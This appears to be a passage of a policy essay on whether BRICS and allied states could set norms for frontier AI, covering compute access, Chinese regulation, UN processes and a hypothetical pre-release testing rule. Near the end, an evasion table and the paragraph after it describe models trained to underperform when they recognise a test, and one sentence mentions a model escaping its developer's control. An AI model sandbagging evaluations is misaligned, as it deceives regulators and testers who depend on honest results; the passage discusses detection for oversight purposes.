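The table measures electrical power and includes data centres that run ordinary websites and office software. China is much further behind in AI chips. Huawei, its leading designer, will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as the American company Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts its capacity at about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

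Chinese companies therefore rent Nvidia chips abroad. A common compromise is to train models in South-East Asia and run them in China, according to Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026). Contracted data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor rose from under 0.4 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts. Tencent will use 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Indonesia through the British company Nscale, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

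Indonesia and Malaysia, both WAICO signatories, can offer developers land, electricity and buildings, but Washington controls the supply of chips. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that give Chinese companies "significant" computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule also requires licences for sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

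### Four routes compared

| Route | Who acts | Lever | Nearest example | Weak link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese law | Chinese regulators | Permission to offer AI services in China | Tests before a chatbot's launch | Rules concentrate on content and on services inside China |
| Conditions in member states | Ministries and regulators | Contracts, market access, building permits | Italy's block on ChatGPT | People can download open weights, and developers can train elsewhere |
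| The UN | Any member state | Votes and scientific evidence | The cybercrime convention | No authority over companies |
| US-China understanding | The two governments | Authority over almost every frontier developer | Climate diplomacy in 2014–16 | No detailed text to join |

### Chinese law and company practice

Under rules from 2023, China requires a company to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. Most of the risks the standard covers concern political content, discrimination, business conduct and personal rights.

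A norm could use the same process. Chinese diplomats would agree to a sentence on biological weapons in BRICS or WAICO, the standards committee would add that hazard to the tests, and Moonshot or Alibaba would have to pass them before launch. China could add the tests without any grouping, but a public promise would give the other members a reason to ask about the results and a way to notice if China stopped running the tests.

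The committee has already described the hazards in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment considers it a significant change from the 2024 version. It covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, responds to the spread of open-source models, and introduces a method for grading risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the 2024 version as closer to a "declaration" of goals and principles. Version 2.0 has detailed technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

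Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, said on the internet regulator's website that the framework's main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping AI under human control. China Daily reports that he also linked this to humanity's long-term survival. The framework is guidance, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

In July 2025, Wang's laboratory published a more detailed *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that no model should cross. When the laboratory tested recent models, it found none beyond a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Regulators could use the results as a Chinese starting point for thresholds instead of borrowing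 American ones.

Chinese companies have made less precise commitments than the laboratory. Seventeen, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024 and promised to test their models for weaknesses. But METR's 2025 list of companies with published frontier safety policies included no Chinese companies.

Moonshot took a more concrete step in October 2026. To make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to hackers, it removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the simulated tasks on which the model practised, but kept the material that teaches general coding. The model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5 per cent, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

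The earlier model had scored only 33 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Removing the material therefore cancelled about a sixth of the improvement, and Moonshot still published a model much better at hacking than its predecessor. Developers can evidently reduce a dangerous skill before release, but this method reduced it only slightly. Good general programmers can work out a lot about hacking for themselves, and models probably can too.

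Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The principle is useful, but it seems to allow any open model weaker than the best closed one. A criminal banned from Anthropic's service could still gain a new ability from such a model.

The Chinese government proposed export controls in the same month. AsiaOne reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict tools that search for software flaws. An earlier AsiaOne report, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), says the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The 2023 rules have a similar gap, since they do not cover models that developers do not offer to the public in China. Beijing would have to close both gaps to control what its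 companies publish for users abroad.

### Conditions on sale, purchases and data centres

Other members can require an independent test before their ministries buy a model, or before anyone sells it in the country.

Italy has shown that a country can get even an American company to change its product by blocking it. Its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later after adding privacy information and age checks. The authority also blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, but it could not stop Italians from downloading the weights and running the model themselves.

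Countries with large markets have more bargaining power over companies. Jiang describes the "Brussels Effect", in which multinational companies apply the European Union's rules worldwide because they want to keep its customers. Jiang sees this as outside pressure on BRICS members, but India and Brazil could try the same method. The method suits tests before release because a developer usually trains one model for many countries. But a company such as Google could launch later in India, as companies sometimes do in Europe, so complying with the rule would have to cost it less than the delay.

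Hosting conditions would work through contracts. Indonesia could give a data-centre operator building permits and electricity only if its leases required tenants to declare large training runs and have the finished models tested. Tencent's 6,000 chips could carry out a run large enough to be covered. If each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would reach the invented rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 190 days. The operator can see how many chips a tenant uses and for how long, so it could notice a run of that size without seeing the model.

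A developer could avoid the condition by dividing the work between sites or moving to Malaysia. A grouping would help because ASEAN members could agree on one set of terms and stop developers from choosing the most lenient host.

American policy may weaken this route before anyone tries it. When Caijing reported on the rentals in August 2026, most were legal because American controls mainly covered physical shipments of chips. The November rule also covers rented computing power, and CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) predicts much closer scrutiny of outside data centres. If Washington refuses the licences, South-East Asian governments will have fewer Chinese tenants to impose conditions on. American tenants are even harder to pressure because they can use data centres at home.

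### Taking a norm to the United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report on the evidence. The report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

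A norm would move through this system slowly. A BRICS member would propose it at the Dialogue, and the co-chairs could record support for it in their summary. The co-chairs are then due to seek "common understandings" among governments before the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly could recommend the norm in a resolution, but national parliaments would still have to make it binding.

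BRICS, the SCO and WAICO together have about 42 votes in the UN General Assembly, and would need about 37 more to match the 79 that started negotiations on the cybercrime convention. The United States cannot block such a vote. It opposed the appointment of the panel's experts in February 2026, but the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2.

A government can still keep the norm from reaching its own companies. The panel cannot require OpenAI or Moonshot to hand over a model, and a resolution cannot order either company to delay a release. The process is also slower than the industry. The two Dialogue sessions are about a year apart, while Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro within about three months.

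The panel may be more useful for definitions than for votes. BRICS members could ask it how to measure whether a model gives an untrained person meaningful help with a biological weapon. Governments that distrust both American and Chinese laboratories might accept an answer from experts the Assembly had approved. A regulator in Brasília or Jakarta could then use the same measure without waiting for a resolution.

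### Widening a US-China understanding

Rules adopted by the United States and China could cover almost every frontier developer. In 2023, the former American secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison proposed in *The Path to AI Arms Control* that the two countries work with each other first, because only they had the talent and computing power to train the most advanced models. They expected a wider international order to come later.

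After a US-China summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control".

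The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying the presidents had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Other countries cannot easily join an understanding that its two parties describe differently.

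Climate diplomacy shows how a grouping could help once an agreement has been written. Barack Obama and Xi announced their countries' climate targets together in November 2014, and almost every state adopted the Paris Agreement thirteen months later. The United States and China formally joined it in Hangzhou the day before the 2016 G20 summit, putting pressure on the other leaders there. The agreement took effect that November. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, so this approach also depends on American elections.

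For AI, the incident channel is the easiest part to extend to more countries. The two governments would first have to write down which incidents they report and how quickly. G20 members could then name contact points and receive the same warnings. G20 leaders could endorse this at their Miami summit, although South Africa's exclusion would leave one BRICS member without a say. ASEAN and the African Union could connect their own members later.

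Distrust could stop the process early. In July 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model's abilities by training on its answers, and of using Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around export controls. Caijing reports that China's foreign ministry replied the next day that it opposed the politicisation of technology. A company might hesitate to report an incident if it expected the other government to use the details in a trade dispute. The first notices might therefore have to be brief and describe only the danger, for example by naming the software an AI agent had attacked.

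### A modest norm, worked through

The following rule is invented, but most of its parts have a precedent:

> Before publishing the weights of a model that outperforms every open-weight model already available, a developer shall give an approved laboratory 30 days to test the model's ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. The laboratory shall publish its main findings. Members shall not buy models released without the required test. A member that learns of a serious AI incident shall notify the others within 72 hours.

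China would have to sign, because the rule would mostly apply to Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. The United Arab Emirates also has developers that publish models. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa could join as buyers and receive warnings. India could do the same if it could approve its own laboratory. China could propose the rule as a separate BRICS document in 2027, or ask WAICO's Council to set up a working group on it.

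The threshold moves with the technology, so the rule does not rely on a fixed number of training operations that would become outdated. Most developers could publish without waiting, because a new model that is weaker than existing open models usually adds little danger. Members would need to agree on a test of which model is stronger, and change its questions regularly so that developers could not prepare for them.

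British and American government institutes have already done something similar. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the best recent models at cyberattacks. Testers gave it 41 tasks based on flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average, according to TechInformed.

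The exercise also showed why testers need time and access. The way they had to host the model meant they could run only some of their tests, which made their overall estimate less certain. They also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot published the weights afterwards.

Moonshot scheduled publication of the weights for each of its last two models about 11 days after introducing the model. A 30-day test starting at the introduction would delay publication by about 19 days. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that would have increased the lag behind the closed models from 64 days to 83. Such a delay matters in a fast market, though Moonshot could still have sold the model as an online service during the test.

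| What inspectors would check | How | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| The test came before release | Compare the dates of the test and the publication | Publish through a foreign subsidiary, or arrange a "leak" |
| The published model is the tested one | Compare digital fingerprints of the files | Publish an add-on later that restores a dangerous skill |
| The test measured the model's full ability | Test a version without safeguards and train it further | Train the model to do badly when it recognises a test |
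| No dangerous model fell below the threshold | Test specialised models as well | Publish a hacking model with poor general scores |
| Members reported serious incidents | Compare notices with reports from victims and researchers | Define "serious" narrowly, or avoid investigating |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If someone changes even one parameter in a model's file, the code changes too. The laboratory could publish the fingerprint with its findings, and anyone could compare it with the fingerprint of the released file. This is one of the few checks on AI that cost almost nothing and do not require people to trust the developer.

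Testing a version without safeguards is essential for open models, since users can remove the safeguards themselves. A model that deliberately does badly on a test is harder to detect. Testers can train it further on the dangerous task and see whether its score jumps suspiciously, but this takes skill and computing power that most members lack.

China and California already require some companies to report incidents. Since November 2025, China has required many network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the hypothetical rule, a government would share what it learned with the other members.

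Such notices would work best for models that a company runs itself. Moonshot may never learn that someone has used a downloaded copy of its model to attack a hospital in Nairobi, but Kenya's government might. The duty to notify therefore has to cover what any member learns, even if that member has no developer of its own.

The rule would allow the weights to be published after a bad result, but other governments would get a warning beforehand and could tell hospitals and banks which flaws to fix first. A ban on publication in such cases would protect them better, though China would be much less likely to accept it in a first agreement.

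### Is an agreement without the United States worthwhile?

Guterres's argument that every nation should have a say, which Xinhua reported from WAICO's launch, also applies to norms for frontier AI companies. Jiang says BRICS will remain passive in writing AI rules unless its members act together. On this view, waiting for the United States would leave most of the world with no rules of its own.

There is also a practical case, which depends more on China than on the number of members. Chinese companies publish the most capable open-weight models, and a testing rule that China enforced would cover those models even if no American company took part. Closed American models would remain outside the rule, but their developers keep some control over them after release.

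Members could also get early warning by testing closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights appeared 64 days after a closed model with a similar score. In an interval like that, testers can learn what models at that level can do, and members could prepare before an open model catches up. American cooperation would make this easier, but any laboratory that can buy access to the closed model could do some of the testing.

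Kissinger and Allison's argument supports the opposite conclusion. If only two countries can build the most advanced models, an agreement without one of them leaves out many of the most important decisions. American companies usually reach new capabilities first and may use a model internally for months before releasing it. A rule on Chinese open weights would not cover an American model that escaped its developer's control during that time.

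Anthropic takes a related position in its scenarios for 2028. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but argues that the talks would be more productive if America had a large lead. To build that lead, it wants tighter controls on China's access to computing power. Anthropic would benefit commercially from a wider lead, and Beijing would be unlikely to see such controls as an invitation to cooperate. Still, some people who take the dangers seriously might put American strength ahead of an early agreement for the reason Anthropic gives.

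The invented rule would also have a limited effect on its own, because the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, by Raschka's figures. If China stopped a dangerous release, an American company might publish an equally capable model three months later without testing it. Three months would be enough time to repair some software, but not to build lasting defences against biological attacks.

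The case for going ahead is therefore strongest for open weights and incident notices, which cost little and would not prevent a later agreement with Washington. It is weak for loss of control, since the most advanced closed models are American. China might also tire of a rule that delayed Moonshot's releases but not Amazon's. Members could reduce that risk by agreeing to review the rule after a year and by inviting American developers to use the same laboratories voluntarily.
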